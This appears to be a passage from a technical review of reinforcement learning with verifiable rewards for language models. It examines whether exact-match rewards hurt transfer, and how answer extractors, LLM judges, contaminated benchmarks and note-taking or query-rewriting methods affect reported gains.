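The percentages also exaggerate the contrast between domains. They appear to be relative falls, like those in the paper's other ablations (tests that remove one part of a system). If the out-of-domain datasets were MuSiQue and Bamboogle, as elsewhere in the paper, a 17.03% fall is about 3 points on MuSiQue, where the full system scored 18.6%, and about 8 points on Bamboogle, where it scored 49.6%. The in-domain fall is nearly 3 points on each dataset. Much of the extra out-of-domain loss could therefore come from about ten Bamboogle questions.

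The single-reward model also seems to perform much better than the untrained one. With an untrained answering model, the system scored 10.5% on MuSiQue and 28.0% on Bamboogle. If the single-reward model's scores were 17% lower than the full system's on both benchmarks, they would be about 15% and 41%. The result therefore shows that one training method beat another, and gives no sign that training with the single reward degraded the model.

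A test on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, involved a larger domain shift. The 8-billion-parameter version of TRIO scored 76.6%, while *Search-R1* scored 56.8%, below the 71.6% of Iter-RetGen, an untrained method that alternates between searching and answering. The gap between TRIO and *Search-R1* can't be attributed to the reward, because TRIO's training also included exact match and the systems differ in too many other ways.

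### Language models as judges

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, to answer factual questions about pictures using image and text searches. They checked answers by exact match in one run and used GPT-4o as the judge in the other. The first column of scores is for the untrained model when it had to make both kinds of search.

| Test set | Untrained (%) | Exact-match reward (%) | GPT-4o reward (%) |
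|---|---|---|---|
| FVQA-test (in-domain) | 52.9 | 59.1 | 62.1 |
| InfoSeek (in-domain) | 53.7 | 57.1 | 59.1 |
| MMSearch (out-of-domain) | 52.2 | 55.6 | 61.9 |
| SimpleVQA (out-of-domain) | 51.6 | 58.1 | 59.8 |
| LiveVQA (out-of-domain) | 48.0 | 48.5 | 54.7 |

The model trained with the judge scored 3.8 points higher on average than the one trained with exact match. Its lead was 2.5 points in-domain and 4.7 points out of domain, roughly as expected if exact match encouraged narrower learning. Even so, the exact-match model beat the untrained model on every test set, including the three out-of-domain ones.

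The main weakness is that the same GPT-4o prompt supplied the training reward and scored the tests. Unlike the exact-match model, the model trained with this judge had a chance to learn any quirks in its scoring. A test with human graders or a different judge would be more convincing.

The GPT-4o-trained model also searched more, using 82.6% of its allowed searches on average, compared with 77.3% for the exact-match model. But extra searching does not explain its largest gains, because on LiveVQA, which contains questions about recent news, it searched less than the exact-match model and scored 6.2 points higher. Wu and colleagues list other drawbacks of the judge, including possible bias, higher training costs and mistakes on questions beyond its knowledge.

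A smaller judge can reduce the compute needed. Su and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 judgments made by a 72-billion-parameter model, then used the smaller model to provide the reward. In the results they call "out-of-distribution", training with the smaller judge gave 39.8% accuracy on the NaturalReasoning dataset, compared with 29.4% for training with a rule-based check. On WebInstruct, a collection of questions from the web, the scores were 44.0% and 33.9%.

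These results are good for the verifier, but they provide little evidence about transfer in the models trained with it. For each dataset, Su and colleagues trained a new model on 30,000 questions and tested it on 5,000 others, so the test questions were in-domain for the model even though they were out-of-domain for the verifier. The rule-based check also tested for containment rather than an exact match. As in *MMSearch-R1*, the scoring may favour the learned verifier, because its 72-billion-parameter teacher model also marked the tests.

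### Equivalent answers and transfer between subjects

Xiao and colleagues provide better evidence about transfer between subjects, because they compared exact match with other rewards while keeping the training questions and algorithm fixed. They trained two Qwen3 base models, once on 7,500 mathematics problems and once on 50,000 non-mathematical university questions from WebInstruct. The other rewards included a rule-based check that accepts mathematically equivalent answers and their own conditional expectation reward. The table gives unweighted averages over four mathematics tests and two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge.

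| Model and training subject | Test subject | Before training (%) | Exact match (%) | Rule-based (%) | Conditional expectation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics | Mathematics | 30.5 | 43.0 | 47.9 | 48.1 |
| 4B, mathematics | General (out-of-domain) | 31.5 | 35.5 | 47.4 | 46.5 |
| 8B, mathematics | Mathematics | 38.5 | 43.4 | 51.5 | 51.3 |
| 8B, mathematics | General (out-of-domain) | 39.5 | 47.5 | 50.5 | 49.9 |
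| 4B, general | General | 31.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| 4B, general | Mathematics (out-of-domain) | 30.5 | 45.6 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| 8B, general | General | 39.5 | 51.2 | 52.2 | 54.1 |
| 8B, general | Mathematics (out-of-domain) | 38.5 | 48.7 | 51.4 | 51.5 |

The 4B model trained on mathematics gives the strongest evidence against exact match. It gained only 4 points on general knowledge with exact match but almost 16 with the rule-based check. On MMLU-Pro, one of the two general tests, it scored 46.7% with exact match and 62.5% with the rule-based check. The rule-based check's lead in mathematics was much smaller, about 5 points.

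In the 8B model, the rule-based check led by about 8 points in mathematics but only 3 in general knowledge, the opposite of the 4B model's pattern. A cause that specifically damaged transfer should have produced a larger gap out of domain than in mathematics in both models. Xiao and colleagues scored the multiple-choice tests by exact match, so some of the 4B model's gap may also reflect how it wrote its chosen option.

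Exact matching hurt performance most when the training problems were mathematical. This is probably because equivalent mathematical answers can be written differently, such as "0.5" and "1/2", so exact matching rejects more correct answers. Both exact-match models scored higher in mathematics after training on the general questions than after training on mathematics, although the general set was also much larger.

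Partial credit mattered less than accepting equivalent answers. The rule-based check gives only 0 or 1, but after mathematics training it did about as well as the conditional expectation reward. After general training, the conditional expectation reward led by about 2 points on general knowledge, but it was slower. Training the 4B model on general questions took 45.2 hours with exact match, 54.7 with the rule-based check and 67.4 with the conditional expectation reward at $M = 16$. Reducing $M$ to 4 cut the last figure to 55.6 hours and lowered the average score by only 0.7 points.

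Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the effect of the reward from that of the training prompts. In each run, they used PPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts from mathematics, WebInstruct or open-ended conversations. The reward came from either an answer check or a reward model trained on human preferences, which scores the whole response without seeing the reference answer. The mathematics check accepted equivalent answers, and a small language model checked the WebInstruct answers, so neither check required an exact string match.

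| Prompts and reward | MATH500, mathematics (%) | GPQA, science (%) | HumanEval, code (%) | AlpacaEval 2, conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 43.4 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 49.0 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| WebInstruct, answer check | 77.6 | 38.9 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| WebInstruct, reward model | 78.6 | 45.5 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
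| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics with an answer check transferred well to code and improved conversation. Replacing the answer check with the reward model changed the mathematics scores little, but it improved conversation a great deal when the prompts came from WebInstruct. Yin and colleagues suggest that responses to those questions can differ more in ways other than the final answer.

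The only score below the base model's in this table is on GPQA, after WebInstruct training with an answer check. Training on the same prompts with the reward model did not lower the score below the base model's. This is weak evidence against exact match, because the drop is about nine questions and the checker was a language model. The reward model also had drawbacks. Scores on MBPP, a second coding test, were 4 to 6 points lower than with an answer check on the same prompts, and responses in conversation grew longer as the training prompts became more open-ended.

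### Separating misformatted answers from wrong ones

Exact match also gives zero to a right answer that the answer extractor cannot find. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, argue that this makes models depend on the wording of their training prompts. If a model follows the required format with probability $p_f$ and is right with probability $p_c$, and the two are independent, the share of the reward's variance that reflects correctness among properly formatted answers is

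$$\frac{1-p_c}{1-p_f\,p_c}.$$

When both probabilities are 50%, the share is two thirds. When the model formats 95% of its answers properly, the share rises to 95%, so the problem should mostly disappear once the model has learned the format.

Prompt-invariant RLVR gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 if the extractor finds no answer. A score for similarity in meaning adds at most 0.01, so "November 1863" would still count as wrong and receive almost no reward. This reward therefore addresses a different problem from the tolerant checks. The method also trains the model on five prompt templates, makes small adversarial changes to its internal representation of the instructions, and penalizes the model if its output changes.

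Tang and colleagues tested models that answer questions about images, first with the original prompt and then with reworded ones. They report that rewording lowered scores by an average of at most 1% with their method and about 3% with GRPO, but the 3% figure describes only one of their two base models. Averaged over seven benchmarks, rewording lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 2.9 points with GRPO and 0.1 points with the new method. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the drops were 1.3 and 0.5 points, respectively.

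Varied prompts account for much of the improvement. GRPO with its ordinary reward and the same five templates lost only 1.1 and 0.9 points. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their ablation does not isolate the added effect of the new reward or the adversarial changes. They treat differences within 1.5 points as inconclusive, and most of the remaining differences are that small.

Rewording is also a different kind of shift from a new dataset or subject. Results were mixed on the three of the seven benchmarks that were also out-of-domain. With the original prompt, GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on GMAI-MMBench, a medical test, from 44.8% to 42.1%. Adding templates left it at 42.2%, while the full method kept it at 44.8%. This is some evidence that the reward or the adversarial training prevented a loss. But under rewording, the full method lost 2.7 points on the same benchmark, slightly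 more than GRPO did.

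## Score changes caused by answer format or contaminated tests

A benchmark score measures ability well only if a program can find the answers in the model's text and the model has not already seen the questions. When either condition fails, reinforcement learning can change a score substantially while the model's answers stay much the same. Both problems affect the evidence on transfer, because researchers often measure transfer on old public benchmarks and extract the answers from generated text.

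### The same outputs, scored twice

An answer extractor is the program that finds the final answer in a model's text before comparing it with the reference. Some extractors read only the contents of `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around an answer, while others also accept phrases such as "the answer is B".

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The question asks for the average speed of a girl who ran 100 metres in 20 seconds. Qwen2.5-7B ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained by reinforcement learning ends with the letter B in a box. Both are right, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers marks the first one wrong.

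Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, that extractor reports that training raised accuracy by 30.6 points. Lyu wrote a "fixed" extractor, which applies the same rules to both models and accepts an answer stated either in the box or in the text. It finds a gain of 9.8 points in the same outputs. If $h$ is the public extractor and $\omega$ the fixed one, the two gains are

$$g_{\text{rep}} = \mathrm{acc}(\text{RL},h) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{base},h), \qquad g_{\text{fix}} = \mathrm{acc}(\text{RL},\omega) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{base},\omega).$$

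The format gain is $D = g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}$, and the format share is $D/g_{\text{rep}}$. Here the format gain is 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain.

Lyu applied this method to published pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained directly from it by RLVR. The main result covers four 7-billion-parameter pairs, two built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one on Qwen2.5-7B and one on Mistral-7B. The training rewards checked answers to mathematics problems, so Lyu treats ARC-Challenge and two broader multiple-choice tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, as out-of-domain.

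The models answered 500 questions from each benchmark under two prompts, one with an instruction to box the answer. Lyu scored the outputs with four extractors copied from public code and counted each combination of model pair, benchmark, prompt and extractor as one comparison. In 46 comparisons, scores from the public extractor showed a clear gain, and the fixed extractor extracted enough of both models' answers to check it.

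The average gain in these comparisons was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The format share was therefore 82%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%.

The cause is that training made the models box their answers more often. Among the out-of-domain outputs in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 26.6% of the base models' outputs contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. (These two figures include two further pairs.) The difference was even wider, 34.7% against 81.9%, on questions where neither model reached the length limit, so cut-off responses do not explain it. On free-form mathematics, the base and trained models both boxed 96% to 97% of their answers, and the box-only extractors measured almost the same gain as the fixed one.

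Correcting for answer format changes which domain seems to benefit more from mathematics training. In cases where the public extractors showed a clear gain on free-form mathematics, the gain averaged 8.7 points with those extractors and 9.9 with the fixed one. The public extractors showed a far larger gain on general knowledge than on mathematics, but with the fixed extractor this out-of-domain gain was less than half the in-domain one.

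The 4.0-point figure may still be too high, because Lyu chose comparisons that already showed a clear gain. Lyu's totals give an average gain of about 1.6 points across all combinations of pair, benchmark and prompt that the fixed extractor could read, including those with no reported gain. Transfer from mathematics to these tests was therefore weak, but not negative on average.

### How far the result holds

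Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so it could be the source of the result. To check this, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without being told which model had written them. A third settled their disagreements, and no person has checked the final readings. These readings matched the extractor's on 98.6% of the responses in which it found an answer. Using them lowers the format share to 77%, mostly because of responses in which the extractor found no answer. In those responses, the language models found a correct answer more often for the trained models than for the base models.

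The format share was 86% when the prompt did not specify an answer format and 79% when it asked for a boxed answer. Pooling every comparison with a non-zero reported gain lowers the share to 75%. The choice of public extractor makes a much larger difference, as the results for the 500 ARC-Challenge questions show.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain after training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two box-only extractors | The last box | +30.6 |
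| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box or an answer stated in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math's extractor | A box first, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line reading "Answer:" and a letter | −1.8 |

Even the fixed extractor seems to overstate the gain here. On a sample of 80 of these questions, both models scored 90% when language models read their outputs. Across all the combinations of pair, benchmark and prompt that Lyu ran, the highest and lowest gains reported for the same outputs differed by a median of 15 points, which is larger than many of the transfer effects that researchers argue about.

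The 82% figure applies only to multiple-choice questions, but search agents give free-form answers. Lyu had too few usable comparisons to say whether out-of-domain free-form answers have the same problem. All four pairs also come from one family of releases.

The effect almost vanished in a larger model. For Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with a different recipe, DAPO, the format share was 2.1% over nine comparisons, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer, the 32B base model gave one in 99.2% of its outputs, so training could barely raise that rate. When the prompt did not ask for a box, the trained model used one in only 14.8% of its outputs. Lyu had decided in advance that a share below 40% on this pair would restrict the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. A single pair is not enough to tell whether the size, the recipe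 or the base model caused the difference.

Lyu also did not split any gain that developers had published. The SimpleRL-Zoo release, which supplied three of the four pairs, reported that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MMLU score from 38.0% to 56.6%. On Lyu's own outputs, with the prompt that asks for a boxed answer, the fixed extractor gives 53.6% before training and 57.4% after. The scores after training nearly agree, but the scores before training differ by more than 15 points. This fits with the published evaluation having missed many of the base model's answers, but that evaluation also used a different prompt and more random sampling, either of which could have lowered the base model's score.

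The problem could be widespread. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases and found 17 sets of out-of-domain multiple-choice results. At least 13 of these sets were based on answers extracted from generated text. Some results in *Breaking Barriers* may have the same problem, including the very large gain on school mathematics by a model trained on programming.

### Losses that may be changes of wording

Training can also change where a model puts its answer, and if an extractor then misses the answer, the model can appear to have lost ability. In a small pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, the base model scored 59 out of 100 with Lyu's fixed extractor, and the trained model scored 40. But the extractor found an answer in 80 of the base model's responses and only 53 of the trained model's. Among the extracted answers, accuracy was 73.8% before training and 75.5% after.

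Lyu concludes that the extractor failed and the model's ability did not fall. This is plausible, but the pilot does not prove it. The 53 readable responses may have been to easier questions, and a model that never states an answer still fails its users. Even so, the 19-point fall alone would be poor evidence of overfitting.

Free-form answers can produce an even larger false loss. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained SmolLM2-1.7B with GRPO to answer questions from 2WikiMultihopQA. The reward came from a judge model, also called SanSi, which assigned a probability to each candidate answer without using the reference answers. The judge can pass its input through the same layers several times before deciding, and Gan and colleagues compared rewards from one, two, four and eight passes. They scored the answers to 3,000 test questions by exact match and token F1, and had a separate model,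 Claude Sonnet 5.5, grade whether each was correct.

| Reward | Exact match (%) | Token F1 (%) | Graded correct (%) | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5 | 39.5 | 37.0 | 2.6 |
| Judge with one pass | 9.6 | 29.1 | 37.5 | 5.5 |
| Judge with two passes | 19.6 | 39.5 | 46.0 | 4.3 |
| Judge with four passes | 29.4 | 45.8 | 51.1 | 3.9 |
| Judge with eight passes | 32.2 | 47.3 | 52.1 | 3.6 |

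With the one-pass reward, exact match fell by more than two thirds while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The model had learned to write longer answers. A typical one was "Dr. Socrates (1935)", where the reference was "Dr. Socrates". With the eight-pass reward, the share of correct answers rose by 15 points, but exact match did not improve.

The reward helps explain the extra words. Gan and colleagues grouped similar answers before asking the judge to choose. Adding one word to an answer of two or more words left it in the same group, so the reward could not favour the shorter version.

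The grader did well when the researchers checked it. It marked as correct all 9,144 answers that exactly matched the reference, and marked as wrong all 499 answers that the researchers had moved to a different question. When the researchers reworded its instructions, it gave the same label to 97.4% of a sample of 500 answers. It also marked at most 0.7% of answers as hedging between several candidates, so the extra words rarely contained additional guesses.

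Overall accuracy stayed at about 37%, but there were real changes on some types of question. With the one-pass reward, accuracy rose by 11.6 points on questions that chain two facts together and fell by 6.8 points on one type of comparison question.

SanSi is only indirect evidence about exact-match training, because its test questions were in-domain and its reward allowed extra words that an exact-match reward would have penalised. But exact-match training can also teach a style of answer, as in the "1863" example, so when exact match drops on a new dataset, the score alone doesn't show whether some or all of the drop is a change of wording.

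Extra words in the answers account for little of the low exact-match scores in *R1-Searcher*. They also cannot explain why Xi and colleagues' 7B search agent got worse at ALFWorld, where success does not depend on writing a short answer.

Exact-match tests can also bias comparisons between rewards, because a model trained with an exact-match reward has practised the answer format that the test requires, while a model trained with a more tolerant reward has not. If the second model still scores higher, the result is more convincing evidence for the tolerant reward. If it scores lower, someone needs to read its answers to check whether they are wrong or only formatted differently.

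### Rewarding format alone, or at random

Rewarding only format can show how much of a gain comes from format. Lyu cites such an experiment from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B earned a reward simply for producing a box. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers.

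Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, ran a similar control on problems that a program had generated. Each problem starts with a range of whole numbers, filters and transforms them, and asks for a single result, such as a count or a median. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 100 of these problems, using three different rewards:

- The correctness reward was 1 if the final integer matched the reference exactly.
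- The format reward was 1 if the response finished and stated an explicit final answer, right or wrong.
- The random reward was 1 or 0 with equal probability.

The scoring program accepted an integer on an answer line or in a box, and otherwise took the last integer in the response. Answer format therefore affected the score less than it would have if the program had accepted only boxed answers. The out-of-domain problems used wider ranges than the training problems and had six to eight steps instead of two to five.

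| Reward | In-domain test (%) | Out-of-domain test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 25.0 |
| Correctness | 78.7 | 29.5 |
| Format only | 63.7 | 27.0 |
| Random | 47.7 | 22.0 |

Only the correctness reward raised in-domain accuracy, so format does not explain its 11.4-point gain. This is evidence in favour of exact match, because that reward used exact match and the problems were new.

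These scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. The format reward did much better when Chaudhry sampled responses at random from the model's probabilities, as many evaluations do. Sampled accuracy rose from 42.5% to 60.3% with the format reward, and to between 70.1% and 77.1% across runs with the correctness reward. Format training reproduced at least half of the correctness reward's gain in sampled accuracy, probably because the untrained model often failed to finish cleanly. Only 77% of its sampled responses had an explicit answer line, compared with 99% after format training.

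The out-of-domain scores are much less reliable. Responses that reached the length limit were counted as wrong. Models trained on these problems with the correctness reward reached the limit on 47.5% of out-of-domain problems, averaged over three seeds, compared with 13.0% for the untrained model. The correctness reward may therefore have helped more than the table shows, but Chaudhry rightly draws no conclusion from these scores. Each control was also run only once, and the scores for the format reward, the random reward and no training differ by only a few of the 200 out-of-domain problems.

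### Tests that the model has already seen

The random reward lowered accuracy in Chaudhry's experiment, but Shao and colleagues had found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced that gain and argued that the model had seen the test during its original training, a problem known as contamination.

To check for memorisation, researchers gave models only the first part of each problem and let them continue. One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers $n$ greater than 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. After reading only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. The table shows how often models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60%.

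| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but to only 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench, a newer test. Guessing short endings can't explain this gap. The gap is strong evidence that the model had memorised a large part of MATH-500.

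Memorised answers raise a score during reinforcement learning only if training makes them easier to retrieve, because the model has the same memories before and after. One obstacle to retrieval was the official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations, which lowered the MATH-500 scores of the two Qwen base models by about 20 to 28 points. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training was only a return to its score without the template.

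They also suggest how a random reward could help. GRPO sets limits on how far one round of updates should move a token's probability, in this case 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move past either limit, 0.4 or 0.6, and random rewards then tend to push it back. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so random rewards tend to push it only upwards, when it drops below 0.68. Random rewards would therefore tend to strengthen what the model was already likely to write, including memorised answers.

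This account is incomplete. If a token at 0.5 usually stays within its limits, as Wu and colleagues say, then a token at 0.85 should rarely fall as far as 0.68, and the upward push would seldom operate. Chaudhry's random-reward run cannot test the idea because it made only one update from each batch of responses, so the limit had no effect.

To create an uncontaminated test, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps. Training with an accurate reward improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. This fits the contamination explanation, although arithmetic also differs from MATH-500 in other ways. The accurate reward gave partial credit for close answers, because exact matches to long decimals were too rare for the model to learn from. The experiment shows that accurate feedback can teach a model something new, but it doesn't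 show that an exact-match reward would have done so here.

Contamination can distort measures of generalisation when it affects only the in-domain test or only the out-of-domain test. Suppose a model trains on mathematics and its developers test it on MATH-500 and on a new set of science questions. If training helps the model retrieve memorised MATH-500 answers, its score on that test will rise by more than its ability in mathematics. The science score won't be inflated in this way, so the gap between the two will look like overfitting to the training domain. If only the science test is contaminated, transfer will look better than it is.

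Many studies of transfer use Qwen models and these mathematics tests, so the doubt applies to a fair amount of the evidence. Wu and colleagues did not examine the question sets that search agents use. Those sets are also public and several years old, and most were available before developers trained the Qwen2.5 models, so they could well be contaminated too.

### Checks for a sound study

A study of whether exact-match rewards harm generalisation should be able to tell a change in ability from the effects described above. That requires the following checks:

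- **Report what the extractor finds.** Lyu recommends naming the extractor and stating how often it finds an answer in the base model's outputs. The same figure for the trained model would have exposed the false loss in the Llama pilot.
- **Score the stored outputs again.** A second extractor that accepts answers in several forms needs no new training. Lyu did all the scoring without a graphics processor.
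- **Grade for meaning as well as exact match.** People or a language model should judge at least a sample of the free-form answers. A model that supplied the training reward should not also be the grader.
- **Give the base model a fair start.** Researchers should try it with and without the chat template, and report its best score alongside the score under the training prompt.
- **Let responses finish.** If training makes responses longer, a tight length limit can turn right answers into wrong ones. The study should report the share of cut-off responses for each model and test.
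- **Change only the reward.** A second run should differ only in its answer check. A format-only run shows how much of the gain needs no correct answers at all. Each version needs several random seeds.
- **Use new questions on both sides.** The in-domain and out-of-domain tests should both contain questions written or generated after the collection of the model's original training data. A clean out-of-domain test is not enough if the in-domain score includes memorised answers.

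## Training models to refine their notes, queries or answers

Some researchers try to prevent narrow learning by making revision part of the task. They argue that a model learns a procedure that carries over to unfamiliar questions if it practises checking and correcting its work, but not if it is rewarded only for the right string. The card-game experiment by Chu and colleagues gives this some support, because reinforcement learning helped much more under the changed rules when the model could revise its answer after feedback.

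A good test would train two models on the same questions with the same reward, let only one revise, and compare both on unfamiliar data. It would also add the revision step to an untrained model, since revising may help even without training. Most studies leave out at least one of these comparisons.

### Notes

A single search typically returns at least 600 tokens of text, much of it irrelevant. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Search and Refine During Think*, built AutoRefine, which makes a search agent write notes of about 100 to 200 tokens after each search. The agent then searches again or answers. The reward works as follows:

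1. The checker compares the final answer with the reference. If they share any words, the reward is the token F1 score.
2. If they share none, the checker joins together all the notes the agent wrote. If the notes contain the whole reference answer, the reward is 0.1.
3. Otherwise the reward is 0.

If the reference answer is "1863", the answer "November 1863" receives a reward of 0.67 regardless of the notes. The answer "1865" receives 0.1 if the notes mention 1863 and 0 otherwise.

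GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when every answer in a group is wrong, even a bonus of 0.1 gives responses with good notes the same advantage that correct answers would have had. The agent can therefore learn from such a group, which it could not do with an exact-match reward.

The bonus still relies on string matching, but applies it to the notes instead of the answer. Notes that say "four months after the battle of Gettysburg" instead of "1863" would not earn it. The check also uses only the text the agent wrote, so it cannot show whether "1863" came from a retrieved page or from memory.

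Shi and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The table shows exact-match scores for Qwen2.5-3B without instruction tuning, alongside the scores they list for *Search-R1*.

| Dataset | *Search-R1*, exact-match reward (%) | F1 reward only (%) | F1 reward and notes (%) | F1 reward, notes and bonus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (in-domain) | 42.1 | 42.2 | 42.3 | 46.7 |
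| HotpotQA (in-domain) | 29.7 | 29.4 | 36.8 | 40.5 |
| TriviaQA | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| PopQA | 41.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.4 | 25.7 | 35.1 | 39.3 |
| MuSiQue | 6.6 | 6.2 | 13.9 | 15.7 |
| Bamboogle | 12.8 | 14.4 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The second and third columns of scores differ only in the note-taking step, so this ablation isolates the effect of refinement. Notes raised the average by 7.5 points out of domain and 3.8 points in-domain, as expected if the argument for refinement is right.

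However, the gains depended more on the number of hops than on the domain. Notes made almost no difference on the three single-hop datasets, but they added 7.4 points on HotpotQA, which was in-domain, and 7.7 on MuSiQue, which was out-of-domain. Much of the extra out-of-domain gain comes from Bamboogle, where a gain of 20 points amounts to 25 questions. In the instruction-tuned model, the gains were nearly equal, at 2.4 points in-domain and 2.8 out-of-domain.

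Shi and colleagues found that note-taking made the agent search more often, which is a likely reason it helped. Having to write down what it had found may have been enough to stop the agent from habitually answering after a single search. The ablation removes notes from both training and testing, and there is no score for an untrained model with the same instructions. The results therefore show that taking notes helps on unfamiliar multi-hop questions, but not that the agent learned a general skill of revising.

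The first two columns of scores compare an exact-match reward with a token F1 reward, and the average is 31.2% for both. If strict matching had caused the poor multi-hop scores, partial credit should have raised them. The two runs come from different studies with similar settings, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it suggests that partial credit does little for a model of this size unless the way it searches also changes.

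The bonus raised scores by another 4.1 points in-domain and 2.5 out of domain. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 45.5%, compared with 40.8% for *Search-R1*. Its lead was similar when any answer containing the reference answer counted as correct, so answer format alone does not explain the advantage. Shi and colleagues report no ablation of the notes at this size.

### Queries

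An agent can also fail because its search queries are poor. *QREF* examined 1,992 batches of queries from WebSailor-32B, a published search agent, and found a fault in 47% of them. Some queries omitted a detail the agent had already worked out, some were too vague, and some repeated one another. One question described a football defender who had been an assistant coach in 2018. The agent searched for "assistant coach defender blog club website", which returned mostly irrelevant pages.

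QREF's query rewriter is a separate 8-billion-parameter model, so the agent does not change. The rewriter first learns from examples written by GPT-5.2, then trains by reinforcement learning. For each training step, the researchers list the entities, such as people or places, that the agent needs to find. They run the original and rewritten queries and compare the results.

| Original queries found the entity | Rewritten queries found it | Score |
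|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | +1.0 |
| Yes | Yes | +0.1 |
| Yes | No | −0.8 |
| No | No | −0.2 |

The reward is the average score over the listed entities. If a step needs four entities and each row of the table applies to one of them, the reward is 0.1/4, or 0.025. Copying the agent's queries gets little reward when they already work and a small penalty when they do not, so training encourages the rewriter to change them mainly when something is missing. A rewrite gets −1 if the program cannot read it, or if its reward is negative and at least half of the queries return nothing.

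This reward also relies on matching strings. A query counts as finding an entity if the entity's name, after normalisation, appears in enough of the returned snippets (three if ten are returned). A page that refers to the same person by another name does not count. But the name is matched against text from the web, so the rewriter cannot earn the reward by recalling a name and writing it down, as AutoRefine's agent could.

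The full system includes a second component that discards irrelevant search results, but the researchers also tested the rewriter alone. It raised WebSailor's score from 10.82% to 12.88% on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require long searches, and from 19.03% to 22.84% on the Chinese version, which has 289. These gains amount to about 26 and 11 questions. The rewriter was not trained on either dataset, so the gains are fair evidence that learned rewriting can work on unfamiliar questions.

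Another comparison, which AutoRefine lacks, suggests that an extra step does not raise scores without training. With the filter in place, an untrained rewriter of the same size left WebSailor at 10.43% on BrowseComp, slightly below its score with neither component. It lowered the score of a stronger agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, from 39.89% to 30.65%. The trained rewriter raised the two agents' scores to 17.61% and 45.62%, respectively.

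Much of that improvement came before reinforcement learning. Training the filter and the rewriter only on examples added 3.2 points, averaged over four benchmarks and both agents, and reinforcement learning added another 1.9. *QREF* shows that a trained rewriter can help on new datasets. But it reports no in-domain score and no comparison with an agent trained on an exact-match reward, so it does not establish whether rewriting prevents overfitting.

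### Answers

Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, trained models to revise their reasoning while writing it. Their method, proactive self-refinement (PASR), lets the model open a marked passage at any point to correct an error, add a missing detail or return to the question. The reward has three parts:

- The format part is +1 if the response uses the markers properly and −1 if it does not.
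- The accuracy part is a score from 0 to 1, which a language model gives after reading the reference answer.
- The refinement part compares that accuracy with the average for several responses written without revision. It is +1 if the new response is clearly better, −1 if it is clearly worse, and −0.5 if there is little difference.

Suppose the unrevised responses have an average accuracy of 0.6 and the margin for a clear difference is 0.1. For a properly formatted response, the total reward is 2.9 at an accuracy of 0.9, 1.1 at 0.6, and 0.3 at 0.3.

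Han and colleagues intend the refinement part of the reward to credit a revision only when it improves on what the model would otherwise have written. As defined, though, this part does not depend on whether the response contains a revision. It compares every response to a question with the same average, so it mostly gives extra credit for accuracy, which a model could earn by getting better at answering the first time.

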